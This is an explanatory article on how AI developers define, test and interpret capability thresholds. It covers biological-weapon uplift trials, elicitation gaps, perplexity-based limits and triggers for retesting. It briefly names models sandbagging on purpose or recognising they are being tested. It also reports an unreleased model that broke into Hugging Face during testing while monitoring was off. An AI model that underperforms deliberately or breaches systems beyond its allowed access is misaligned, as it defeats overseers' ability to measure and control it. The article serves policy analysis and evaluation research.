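# How capability thresholds for AI systems are detected and interpreted

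## What a capability threshold rule is and what it needs in order to work

A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which an AI developer or a regulator requires a new assessment of a model's risks, stronger protections, or a halt. Companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, publish these thresholds in policy documents and promise to act when a model reaches one. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared twelve company policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found that the dangers they most often cover are help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research.

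A capability threshold rule has the form "if a model can do X, then its developer must do Y". This form suits AI because developers cannot tell from a model's design everything it will be able to do. Its abilities come from training, and people discover them by trying the model. The rule lets a company commit to Y while X is still hypothetical and carry it out only once a model can do X. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry body, argues for setting thresholds early because some risks take a long time to prepare for and because safety decisions otherwise become ad hoc.

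For example, in August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of cyber ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, concludes after further tests that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. This finding is the "if" part of the rule. The "then" part requires stronger safeguards, which are measures that make severe harm less likely, such as filters on dangerous requests, limits on who gets access, monitoring of the model's actions, and protection against theft. OpenAI's framework has two levels. High covers abilities that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a model at this level needs its safeguards before release. Critical covers abilities that could open new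 routes, and a model at this level needs its safeguards while it is still in development.

### The working parts

An if-then capability threshold rule depends on seven parts, which in order are wording, indicator, occasion, elicitation, measurement, determination and response. A failure in any of them can stop the rule from working.

A threshold's wording specifies which ability counts. Most developers define that ability as something a person could do with the model's help, such as a novice creating a known biological weapon, rather than as a test score. Microsoft keeps its thresholds qualitative to stay flexible while the science is still developing. METR notes that xAI and the coding-model company Magic rely on numerical benchmarks instead.

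A developer can't ethically test whether a model could help a novice make a weapon by having a novice make one, so it needs an indicator, a measurable result that stands in for the ability. Anthropic used several indicators for its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet: trials of how much the model helped novices, tests of whether it could automate part of the work of acquiring a pathogen, and a score on LAB-Bench, a public set of biology questions. A developer can also set an alert level, a lower value on the same indicator, so that action starts before the model reaches the threshold.

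A threshold has no effect unless someone tests whether a model has reached it, so a policy also has to schedule tests during training, before release, and at intervals afterwards.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, and its result depends on how hard the tester tries to draw out the model's best performance. This work, called elicitation, can involve better prompts, tools, more computing time or further training, and testers can easily do too little of it. In a review of its first year under its own policy, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts, though it judged the risk of substantially underestimating the model's abilities to be low.

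Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, which makes dangerous capabilities harder to measure. If a model refuses to answer a question about pathogens, the refusal doesn't show whether it knows the answer. Testers therefore often use a version with the refusals removed or never trained in, which developers call "pre-mitigation" or "helpful-only". Its score also matters for the released model, because a user may find a way around the refusals, and someone who steals the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) can train the refusals away.

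Measurement turns the test runs into a score with a margin of error, because the same model may succeed on a task in one attempt and fail in the next. When outsiders measure a model, the quality of the result also depends on evaluator access, meaning the models, information, people and time that the developer gives them.

A threshold rule also needs a determination, the formal decision on whether a model has reached the threshold. Developers usually report it in a system card, the document that sets out a model's tests and results at release. Test scores seldom settle the question alone. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. When a developer cannot rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, it may make a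 precautionary designation, which means treating the model as if it had.

The response is whatever the rule demands: reassessment, more safeguards, a delay or a halt.

Not every policy contains the whole chain. In METR's December 2025 count, nine of the twelve companies had capability thresholds, but only seven had committed to full elicitation. Magic and xAI had thresholds without that commitment, which left open how hard they would test whether a model had crossed one. xAI also did not state when it would run its tests.

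### True ability, measured ability and the two errors

The threshold is the level of ability that triggers the response. A developer would like to compare it with the model's true ability, which is what the model could do if someone drew out its best performance. But the developer can only compare it with measured ability, which is what the model did in the test.

A test result can differ from a model's true ability, which makes two errors possible. In a missed crossing, the model's true ability has reached the threshold but its test result has not, so the developer goes ahead with safeguards that are too weak. In a false alarm, the test result has reached the threshold but the true ability has not, so the developer adds safeguards it did not need.

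Suppose, for example, that a score of 60 on some test corresponds to the threshold. A model could score 66 with good elicitation, but hurried testers get only 52 out of it, so they miss that it has crossed the threshold. The 14-point difference is the elicitation gap. An alert level of 50 would have caught this model. It would also have flagged a weaker model that scores 51 and could never score above 54, and that model's developer would have prepared for a danger that did not exist. Lowering the alert level reduces missed crossings but increases false alarms, and no level eliminates both while the measurement stays poor.

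Missed crossings and false alarms also have different causes. Passing a test is good evidence that a model has the ability tested, but a model may fail either because it lacks the ability or because the tester didn't bring it out. The model may also have underperformed deliberately (sandbagging), perhaps because it recognised that it was being tested (evaluation awareness). Poor elicitation and sandbagging both push measured ability below true ability, which makes missed crossings more likely. False alarms come more often from the choice of indicator. For example, a model may answer written questions about laboratory work very well and still be of little use to a novice in the lab.

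*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) gives an idea of the consequences of each error. During testing in the summer of 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI was not running its monitoring on that model because, according to its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do. A missed crossing works the same way, with a low estimate of ability leaving a protection switched off, although the account does not describe a formal determination that went wrong. OpenAI has since made monitoring mandatory for its most capable training runs, which adds roughly 20% in computing overhead. A developer that acted on a false alarm would take on overhead of that kind for no benefit.

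### From one company's policy to law

METR proposed such policies in 2023, and Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September of that year. It paired levels of capability with required protections, which Anthropic called AI Safety Levels. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the company also committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* followed on 18 December 2023. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024. AGORA's summary, *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024), lists "Critical Capability Levels" for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research.

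That same month, at an international AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments and agreed to publish policies of this type. Four more joined later. As of December 2025, METR counted twelve published policies.

Lawmakers then built on the company frameworks, which GovAI describes as a foundation for California's Senate Bill 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. The Californian law requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework that covers, among other things, the thresholds they use to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. In the wording that METR reproduces, developers set these thresholds themselves. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is more specific about the form thresholds take. Its signatories must define tiers of risk in terms of model capabilities, make the tiers measurable,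 and include at least one that the model has not yet reached. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive outlined legislation that would go further, requiring risk assessment, testing and auditing, and evaluators embedded inside the companies (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).

The companies have revised their policies often. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is at version 3.4, effective 8 July 2026. A rewrite in February had separated the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article of 12 November, still treated version 3.4 as current. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is at version 2, dated 15 April 2025. OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, but two weeks later it still designated Astra under the existing one. Google DeepMind's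 framework (2025) is at version 3.1, dated 17 April 2026, which added "Tracked Capability Levels" that prompt assessment and proportionate mitigation before a model reaches a critical level.

### Why capability became the trigger

A rule of this kind could use a trigger other than capability. The Frontier Model Forum compares capability with two alternatives, training compute (the amount of calculation used to train a model) and estimated risk (the probability of a harm combined with its size).

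| Trigger | What the developer must establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | How much calculation the training run used | Tracks danger loosely |
| Estimated risk | How likely a harm is, and how large | Too little data for a reliable estimate |
| Capability | What the model can do | Has to be found by testing, and leaves out how people will use the model |

Compute works as a trigger to the extent that larger training runs have produced more capable models. But algorithms have improved, so a developer can now reach a given capability with less compute than before. A compute threshold may therefore miss a small, dangerous model while flagging many large, harmless ones for evaluation. The Forum would use compute as a first filter at most.

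Estimated risk is closest to what people care about, and other industries use it. Aviation regulators set an acceptable probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour. They can do this because they have long records and understand well how aircraft fail. AI developers don't have such records or such an understanding of how their systems fail. Someone would also have to decide how much expected harm is acceptable, and the Forum thinks many parties should settle that together.

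Capability is more closely tied to harm than compute is, and it is easier to measure than risk. In Meta's variant of a capability threshold, the company starts with outcomes it considers intolerable, describes scenarios that would lead to them, and assesses whether its model would uniquely enable one of those scenarios.

The case for basing thresholds on capability is practical, and the Forum offers no data on how closely test results correspond to real harm. Capability is also harder to measure than compute. Two competent teams may find different levels of capability in the same model, whereas two people with the same compute records should arrive at the same number. A developer can also plan compute before training starts, but has to discover capability through testing. The Forum leaves open how anyone should determine that a model has crossed a threshold. Seventeen months later, Anthropic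 still wrote that it could not specify in much detail beforehand which evaluations would settle the question.

### Two senses of a threshold shift

A model that was below the threshold last month may be above it today. This threshold shift can happen because either the model's ability or the threshold changed.

Whether a model meets a capability threshold can change because a developer trains a stronger model, gives an existing one better tools, or rewrites the threshold. In May 2026, Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons to fit the danger it had in mind more closely. A month earlier, it had clarified that a "doubling" in its threshold for AI research meant a doubling in the progress of AI capabilities, not in researchers' productivity. Anthropic did not consider this a significant change of substance, but for readers who had understood "doubling" to mean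 productivity, the threshold had changed even though the models had not.

Changing circumstances can shift a threshold even if nobody edits its text. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have such extensive access to sensitive assets that sabotage by them could plausibly raise the odds of a global catastrophe. An unchanged model can come to meet that description because a company relies on it for more work and gives it more access. Some developers guard against this kind of shift by fixing a baseline. OpenAI measures how much a model helps would-be makers of biological weapons compared with the tools available in 2021. If it used today's tools as the baseline, each new release by a competitor would increase the help the next model had to provide to reach the threshold.

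One recent case fits neither sense neatly, because Anthropic was forecasting a change in ability that it had not yet measured. Zinner, whose newsletter credits a bot as co-author, quotes a filing of 10 November 2026 in which Anthropic determined that it had met its threshold for AI research, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected of future models. In the system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, Anthropic had judged, with some uncertainty, that this model did not meet the threshold. The policy allows for both judgments, since it counts acceleration that Anthropic will "observe or expect".

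## How a feared ability is turned into something testable

A developer starts with a danger, such as a small group making a biological weapon with an AI model's help, and has to turn it into something a test can measure. It must first decide who the attackers are, which part of their work the model would do, how much help would matter, and what they could do without the model. It then chooses tasks that resemble this work and sets a score that a worrying model would reach.

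The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) breaks the danger down into the bottlenecks an attacker faces: getting a plan, materials and equipment, a working weapon and a way to release it. A developer can test how much a model helps with each. Because good advice doesn't supply a laboratory or dangerous materials, the Forum recommends using the threshold mainly to decide whether a model needs further assessment or more safeguards.

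### Anthropic's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy has one threshold for known weapons (labelled CB-1 in the company's system cards) and another for novel ones (CB-2). A model reaches the known-weapons threshold if it can "significantly help" people with "basic technical backgrounds" to create or obtain a chemical or biological weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage, and to deploy it. Anthropic's example of such a background is an undergraduate degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics.

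A model reaches the novel-weapons threshold if it can "functionally substitute" for the scarce human expertise that is currently the main barrier to developing new weapons. In Anthropic's scenario, a well-resourced team uses the model to do the whole job, from design to deployment, when it would otherwise have had to recruit one of a small number of world-leading specialists. According to the footnotes, the team might have millions of dollars and the support of recent PhD graduates from top programmes, and the "small number" might be in the hundreds. "Otherwise" might mean a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Anthropic offers these details as examples, so a reader can depart from them and still claim to follow the policy.

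Almost every term in these thresholds requires judgement, including "significantly help". If 2 in 100 novices could complete a task alone and 6 in 100 could with the model, the model triples their success rate, but 94 still fail. The tripling may alarm someone worried about millions of users, while someone considering a single attacker may point out that he would probably fail anyway. The Frontier Model Forum found the same vagueness in all the company thresholds it compared in May 2025, which describe the help as "significant", "meaningful" or "material" and leave the developer to decide how much that is.

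The phrase "basic technical backgrounds" covers both a software engineer and a microbiology graduate, and a trial that recruits microbiologists will probably give a different result from one that recruits programmers. Anthropic's human trials for its model Claude Mythos 5, in June 2026, don't resolve this ambiguity because they relied on people with more training than the threshold describes. Anthropic put a biologist with a PhD on each team in its biological trial and recruited PhD chemists for its chemical one.

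Changing a conjunction can change what a threshold covers. In the 2025 wording that the Forum reproduces, Anthropic's equivalent threshold covered help in "obtaining, producing, or deploying" a weapon. The current version covers help to create or obtain a weapon "and deploy" it. Under a literal reading, a model that helped only with production would have met the old threshold but would not meet the new one. In the September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic summarizes the known-weapons ability as meaningful help to synthesize a weapon and does not mention deployment. A reader who relied on that summary would apply a different test from either version of the threshold.

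The 2023 baseline, like OpenAI's 2021 baseline, keeps the bar from rising with each new release, but the Forum warns that a fixed year may become a poor guide as the surrounding technology changes. The conditions of 2023 are also hard to recreate in a trial. Anthropic compared chemists who used Mythos 5 with chemists who had only the internet, but internet access in 2026 differs from access to the best AI model of 2023. The novel-weapons threshold also mixes two dates, because it refers both to the expertise that is "currently" the main barrier and to what a team could have done with the AI of 2023. If AI made this expertise common, it would no longer be the current barrier, although it would have been one in 2023.

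### How two readers can reach opposite verdicts

Anthropic's assessment of Mythos 5 contains evidence for both sides of the novel-weapons question. The company applied version 3.3 of its policy, whose changelog lists no later change to this threshold.

In the exercise that gave the strongest sign of the novel-weapons ability, Anthropic paired each of six biologists with an expert in using language models. Each pair had 16 hours to design a defence against a hypothetical crop disease with the help of Mythos 5. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease and three were generalists. Two of the generalist pairs outperformed all three specialist pairs, and expert graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

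A reader who judges "functionally substitute" by results could conclude that Mythos 5 meets the threshold. The specialists' knowledge gave them no advantage once everyone had the model, and several experts who probed it in other tests said it had done work they would otherwise have taken to a specialist consultant.

Another reader could conclude from the same evidence that Mythos 5 falls short, because the threshold requires the model to carry a team through the whole job. The crop exercise ended with a written plan in one domain. It also had no teams working without the model, so it can't show whether specialist knowledge would have mattered on this task. Reviewers found that Mythos 5 rarely produced an original idea and sometimes went ahead with a plan after detecting flaws in it. In the biological trial, five teams developed dangerous scenarios, and all of their plans turned out to have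 critical gaps.

Anthropic reached the second reader's conclusion, but called it "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". It thought the model could probably speed up expert teams and materially improve their chances, and that it might already replace world-class experts in a few areas. The threshold's wording doesn't specify how many areas would be enough. Two readers could therefore agree on every experimental result but disagree about whether the model meets the threshold, because one thinks a single important area is enough and the other requires all of them.

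### How measurable the published thresholds are

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored twelve company policies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. In the paper's ideal, a company first states the greatest risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity of harm. It then chooses a measurable sign of danger and a measurable standard that its safeguards must meet if that sign reaches a set value.

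The policies fell far short of this, with overall scores from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic and a median of 18%. All twelve scored below 25% on defining the risk they would tolerate, and their thresholds often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any measurable condition. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 54% overall but only 39% on risk analysis and evaluation, the part that includes thresholds. Even the leading companies have few good examples of thresholds to copy from one another, though better examples exist for most other parts of a policy.

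The scores don't measure how good a commitment is or whether the company keeps it, because Stelling and colleagues graded only whether a document contained one. They acknowledge that the scoring involves subjective judgement, and they took their criteria from a framework that one of them, Siméon Campos, had proposed with others. Anthropic has also since rewritten its policy.

A measurable condition would make it easier for readers to agree on whether a model has reached a threshold, but they could agree on the wrong answer. Anthropic dropped fixed tests from its policy in October 2024, arguing that tests chosen in advance might miss new risks or trigger the threshold too early, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve each one beforehand. Since then it has asked for an argument, based on whatever evidence is available, that a model is far enough from the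 threshold. This makes the assessment more adaptable but harder for outsiders to predict.

### The indicators in use

Developers use several kinds of indicator, which differ in how closely they resemble the feared ability. An indicator saturates when models score so high on it that developers can no longer use it to tell a safe model from a dangerous one.

| Indicator | What it measures | What it misses | When it saturates |
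|---|---|---|---|
| Question sets | Knowledge and reasoning on written problems | Whether anyone could act on the answers | When most new models beat the experts |
| Agent tasks | Whether a model can complete a long piece of work with tools | Work outside the computer, and anything the marking scheme omits | When models reliably pass every task |
| Controlled trials with people | How much better people do with the model than without it | Physical work, if the trial ends with a written plan | When participants with the model reach the top of the scale |
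| Expert judgement | How useful and original the work looks to a specialist | Whether the work would succeed in practice | When the experts can no longer check the work |
| Time horizons | The length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate | Abilities in fields that the tasks don't cover | When models complete the longest tasks available |
| Composite indices | A general level of ability across many tests | Any particular danger | When the tests in the index do, unless someone adds harder ones |

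Question sets are easy to run, but models soon score too high on them for the results to be very informative. On a set of virology questions with images, human experts averaged 0.221, which Anthropic uses as its mark for notable ability. Mythos 5 scored 0.56, and Claude Opus 4.8, an earlier model that Anthropic considers less capable, scored 0.47. The two scores still differ, but both are so far above the mark that they give little indication of which model could help someone make a weapon.

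Agent tasks come closer to real work, but their scores depend on the marking scheme. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 two long virology tasks and treated a score above 0.80 as notable. The model scored 0.91 on one and 0.77 on the other, where Claude Opus 4.7 had scored 0.82. Anthropic traced the drop to shorter answers that skipped small steps worth points, and did not believe the model was less capable. Anyone who relied only on the 0.80 threshold would have found the newer model less worrying on this task.

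Controlled trials with people, often called uplift trials, directly test how much a model helps them. The chemical trial compared seven chemists who had Mythos 5 with three who had only the internet, and those with the model did significantly better. With groups this small, one unusually able participant can change the result. Anthropic could not test the participants' plans in a laboratory, so the trial shows only that the model improved them on paper.

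The same difficulty limits expert judgement. Specialists tested Mythos 5 across the stages of weapon development and called it the strongest model they had evaluated. But the experts who guided the model to its most dangerous scenarios also judged how feasible those scenarios were. An external panel from the consulting firm Deloitte reached similar conclusions, which makes the finding more credible, but the panel had no experimental results either.

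Time horizons and composite indices track general progress and measure any specific danger less directly. A model that can finish a day's programming work may be no help in a chemistry laboratory. These indicators are better suited to thresholds for general ability, and Anthropic uses a composite index as part of its evidence on automated AI research.

The Forum suggests using question sets and laboratory tasks to test what a model knows or can do alone, expert probing to test whether it can generate dangerous ideas, and uplift trials to test whether it helps a novice solve practical problems. The Forum thinks no single result is likely to be decisive, and says that nobody yet knows which combination of evidence would be.

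### Why a low score can rule an ability out and a high score cannot establish it

Anthropic tested Mythos 5 on designing RNA sequences and predicting their properties, using unpublished data that the model could not have seen in training. The company calls this test "necessary but insufficient" as an early indicator. Developing a novel biological weapon requires biological design, so a model that fails the design task despite good elicitation very probably can't replace a specialist. A model that succeeds may still be unable to, because developing a weapon also takes production, testing and sound judgement over a long project.

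Fifty-seven people from the leading edge of the US job market for machine learning in biology had taken the same test. Mythos 5's average score was higher than at least three-quarters of theirs on both design and prediction, and one of its eight attempts produced a better design than any of them had. Anthropic still concluded that the model was below the novel-weapons threshold. A low score would have supported that conclusion more strongly and with much less effort.

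This asymmetry holds for any test of one ingredient of a larger ability. Suppose every model that could guide a novice through making a weapon would score at least 80 on a certain biology test. A model that scores 40 can't have that ability, but one that scores 90 might have it or might know a great deal of biology and still give poor practical advice. Once all models score 90, the test can no longer rule any of them out, even if none is dangerous.

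Anthropic has reached this stage with some of its tests. In one, models predict whether altered versions of a harmless virus used in gene therapy will assemble correctly, and the mark to beat is the score of a specialised protein model. Every Anthropic model from Claude Sonnet 4.6 onward has beaten it. For the RNA test, the company found new measures that separate recent models better but did not set marks for them, so they can be used to rank models but not to tell whether a model is close to the threshold.

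When the ruling-out tests saturate, a developer loses its cheapest way of showing that a model is safe. The remaining methods are slower, cost more and depend more on opinion. The burden of proof can also reverse. Anthropic wrote that it would classify Mythos 5 as having the known-weapons ability "by default without compelling evidence to the contrary", and it treated Claude Opus 5 the same way a month later. This is cautious, but readers can no longer infer much from the label about what a particular model can do. Anthropic also says it may analyse a threshold in less detail once the corresponding safeguards are in place, since the answer then matters less to its overall view of the risk.

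The default is still to treat a model as below the novel-weapons threshold. Anthropic decided in September, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 fell short of it. At this threshold, strong scores on the saturated tests prove little, so a developer has to rely largely on reviewers' opinions about whether the model's ideas are good enough.

### Perplexity as a shared measure

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure that does not depend on any particular benchmark. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* suggests that developers agree on common limits based partly on perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Developers already track perplexity during pretraining, when a model learns from a very large body of data before they train it to reason or to be a useful assistant.

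A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. To calculate perplexity, a tester takes text that the model did not train on and records the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. Lambert, in *Perplexity of a probability distribution*, defines perplexity as the geometric mean of the inverses of these probabilities. For n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ:

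perplexity = (1/p₁ × 1/p₂ × … × 1/pₙ)^(1/n)

Suppose a model gives the four tokens in a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. The inverses are 2, 4, 8 and 4, and their product is 256. The model's perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model that gives every token a probability of 1/2 has a perplexity of 2.

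OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, which equals the average prediction error, or "loss", that pretraining reduces. The two models above score 1.39 and 0.69 with natural logarithms, the usual choice. A lower loss means better predictions, so developers would limit development by promising not to go below a set value.

According to Pachocki, GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99 on OpenAI's current test data (lower is better), and GPT-4 scored about 0.91. Strong abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics appeared below 0.8. A model at about 0.76 began to produce what he calls groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems, and he expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.7. If the logarithms are natural, the typical probability a model assigns to the correct next token rose from 37% at GPT-3.5 to 47% at 0.76, and would be about 50%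 between 0.68 and 0.7.

### The case for perplexity

Pachocki's main argument is that perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, remains informative as models improve. The benchmarks that suited GPT-2 and GPT-3 had largely saturated by GPT-4, and modern benchmarks would have been useless for those early models, but perplexity has been usable throughout.

A limit on perplexity could also warn of abilities that nobody has thought to test. A threshold for biological weapons covers only that danger, but a perplexity limit would require developers to stop and investigate before building a generally better model. Pachocki thinks this is urgent because AI may soon speed up pretraining research. He thinks a rush of advances could conceivably come as early as 2027 and outpace progress on monitoring. Measuring the resulting model would reveal these advances whether people or AI systems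 had made them.

Better pretraining methods lower a model's perplexity even with the same amount of compute, so perplexity reflects efficiency gains that a compute threshold misses. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the newsletter writer thezvi quotes a METR employee, speaking personally, who prefers perplexity to compute for this reason.

An older theoretical argument links prediction to general ability. *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* (Liu, 2024) explains Barnett and Besiroglu's proposal that a model that predicts text better, as measured by a lower log-perplexity, can write for longer before a judge can tell its text from a person's. Liu estimated that scaling up a model until it wrote human-like scientific papers would cost about 200 years of world GDP. Less than three years later, OpenAI was reporting new mathematics from its models. The theory gives a reason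 to expect better predictors to be more capable, but it is hard to infer from it when a particular skill will arrive.

Pachocki proposes that developers not cross a limit until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which a person or another model reads an AI system's written reasoning for signs of trouble. On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its co-founder Greg Brockman extended this into a series of capability thresholds. In a statement for OpenAI, they call perplexity the company's "closest approximation of model IQ" and propose using it "alongside other evaluations". A developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards to pass each threshold, and the safeguards for the first should concern how well people can monitor the model. They accept that interpreting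 the standards will require some judgement.

Neither text gives a value for the first limit. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), citing Reuters, noted that Pachocki's essay also did not specify what the milestone was, how anyone would measure it or who would verify it. The later statement narrows the subject to monitoring but does not answer those questions.

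### Objections to perplexity

Pachocki acknowledges that developers use different test data and training mixtures. OpenAI's figures come from its own internal code, which Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes as a fixed snapshot that the company kept out of training. A model trained mostly on code may do better on this test than one trained mostly on books, without being more capable.

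How a model splits text into tokens also affects the result. Suppose two models give the same sentence a total probability of 1/16. A model that splits the sentence into two tokens has a perplexity of 4, and one that splits it into four has a perplexity of 2, although they predicted the sentence equally well. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, has suggested measuring bits per byte instead. This divides the total prediction error by the size of the text in bytes, which is the same for both models.

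Microsoft has shown that a direct comparison is possible. With OpenAI's permission, it tested its MAI-2 Base on OpenAI's data and reported a log-perplexity of 0.819, close to that of the base version of GPT-5.6 Sol. The two companies split text the same way. Suleyman called this access a special case, and other developers would need the same access or a new shared test.

Outsiders can't check the published figures without the test data. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve is partly an artefact of the measurement. thezvi doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits to having little held-out data. Publishing the data would let anyone repeat the test, but developers could then train on it and lower their scores. An independent body could keep a secret test and run it on every company's models, but it would need access to the base models before further training.

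A more serious problem is that perplexity misses improvements made after pretraining. Pachocki himself says that letting a model reason step by step greatly increases its abilities without lowering its perplexity. In thezvi's reading of OpenAI's data, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, though they are almost three years apart. A limit set just below GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all of the progress between them. Such a limit would also give developers a reason to stop pretraining just short of it and work instead on reasoning, tools and other improvements that perplexity does not measure.

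A poor score on a biology test can rule out a feared ability by showing that the model lacks a necessary skill. A poor perplexity score can't show this, because later training might supply the skill.

Perplexity scores are also a weak guide to which particular dangers a model poses. Pachocki writes that nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which score, and that he doesn't know what will appear between scores of 0.68 and 0.7. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, researchers at Google DeepMind object that a low score doesn't prove that a model is accurate. thezvi adds that perplexity and mathematical ability might have improved together only because everything about the models was improving. A few data points from one company's models can't show whether that is the reason.

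Even the spacing of the limits is uncertain. Text is partly unpredictable, so log-perplexity has a floor above zero, but nobody knows where it is. A fall from 0.8 to 0.7 would remove half of the remaining avoidable error if the floor were 0.6, but a quarter if it were 0.4. Pachocki expects small gains near the floor to bring larger leaps in intelligence, so limits set at equal intervals could allow increasingly large jumps in ability.

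These objections apply most strongly to using perplexity alone to decide whether a model is dangerous. If perplexity were used as an alert level, it would only have to identify models that deserve a closer look. For example, developers could agree that any base model below 0.70 on a shared test must go through a full set of evaluations before further training. They would still need another trigger for models that become more capable after pretraining, and separate tests for each danger they want to rule out.

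## When a model must be tested again

A full set of evaluations takes weeks, so a developer can't repeat it after every change to a model. It needs a rule for when the last results are too old to rely on. Such a rule includes a retest trigger, an event after which the developer must assess its models again.

### Five kinds of retest trigger

| Retest trigger | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
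| Calendar interval | A test every six months | Ability may grow a lot within one interval |
| Multiple of training compute | A test when a new model takes four times the compute of the last one tested | Misses gains from better algorithms, tools and later training |
| Release | A test before the public gets the model | The developer may already have used the model for months |
| Jump on a cheap test | A full assessment when an automated coding score rises sharply | Misses abilities that the cheap test doesn't cover |
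| Change in use | A new assessment before a model does research unsupervised | Use grows gradually, with no obvious date |

A calendar interval is the easiest trigger for an outsider to check, but its length is hard to choose. Anthropic's original policy required tests every three months. The company dropped that schedule in October 2024 because it made teams prioritize frequent evaluations over more thorough testing and better methods. A longer interval leaves more time for that work, but models can also improve more between tests.

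A compute trigger makes companies test more often when they scale up faster, but like a compute threshold, it misses gains from better algorithms. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed legislation that would cover only large companies whose models take more than 10²⁵ calculations to train, but the company acknowledges that dangerous models may come to need less compute.

Companies have good reason to test a model before release, because a release has a clear date and is the last chance to keep a dangerous model from the public. But testing only at release is too late for dangers that arise inside the company. The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, for example, was still unreleased. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the law to require a risk assessment whenever a company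 starts training a new frontier model, starts using one internally, or releases one.

A developer can run a quick automated test many times during training and order the full assessment only when the score jumps. But the quick test can saturate, after which its score can no longer rise enough to trigger the full assessment.

A change in use matters most for dangers that depend on what people let a model do. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy has one trigger based on use, which requires the company's regular risk reports to cover any internal model it deploys for large-scale, fully autonomous research. But a company that gives a model a little more work each week may find it hard to say when the research became fully autonomous.

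### How Anthropic's rule changed

Under version 2.2 of the policy, from May 2025, Anthropic first ran a preliminary assessment of whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one it had tested in full. A model needed a full assessment if its effective compute had grown at least fourfold, or if six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and other elicitation had accumulated. The Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, could also order a full assessment. Otherwise the model needed no further testing.

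Effective compute expresses a gain in test performance as an amount of computing. If a new model scores as well as the old one would have with four times the training compute, the new model has four times the effective compute, even if part of the gain came from a better algorithm. Anthropic planned to track this measure during pretraining, on data about subjects such as coding and science. It had no similar measure for improvements in prompting, tools and fine-tuning, so it used calendar time for those instead.

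Once a model qualified, Anthropic aimed to finish the testing and make its decision within about a month. It also had to informally forecast how much the scores might rise before the next full round of testing.

Version 3.4, in effect since July 2026, replaces version 2.2's conditions for testing with deadlines for publishing risk analyses. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its public models and some internal ones. When it releases a model it determines to be "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed publicly, it must publish a separate analysis of that model. The policy does not set a numerical threshold for "significantly".

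Anthropic must analyse an internal model separately if the model could pose risks of sabotage or automated research that significantly exceed those the company has already analysed in public. It has 30 days to publish the analysis after determining that the model meets this description, but the policy sets no deadline for making that determination. For example, if Anthropic starts using a model on 1 March and makes the determination on 20 April, the analysis is due by 20 May, 80 days after use began.

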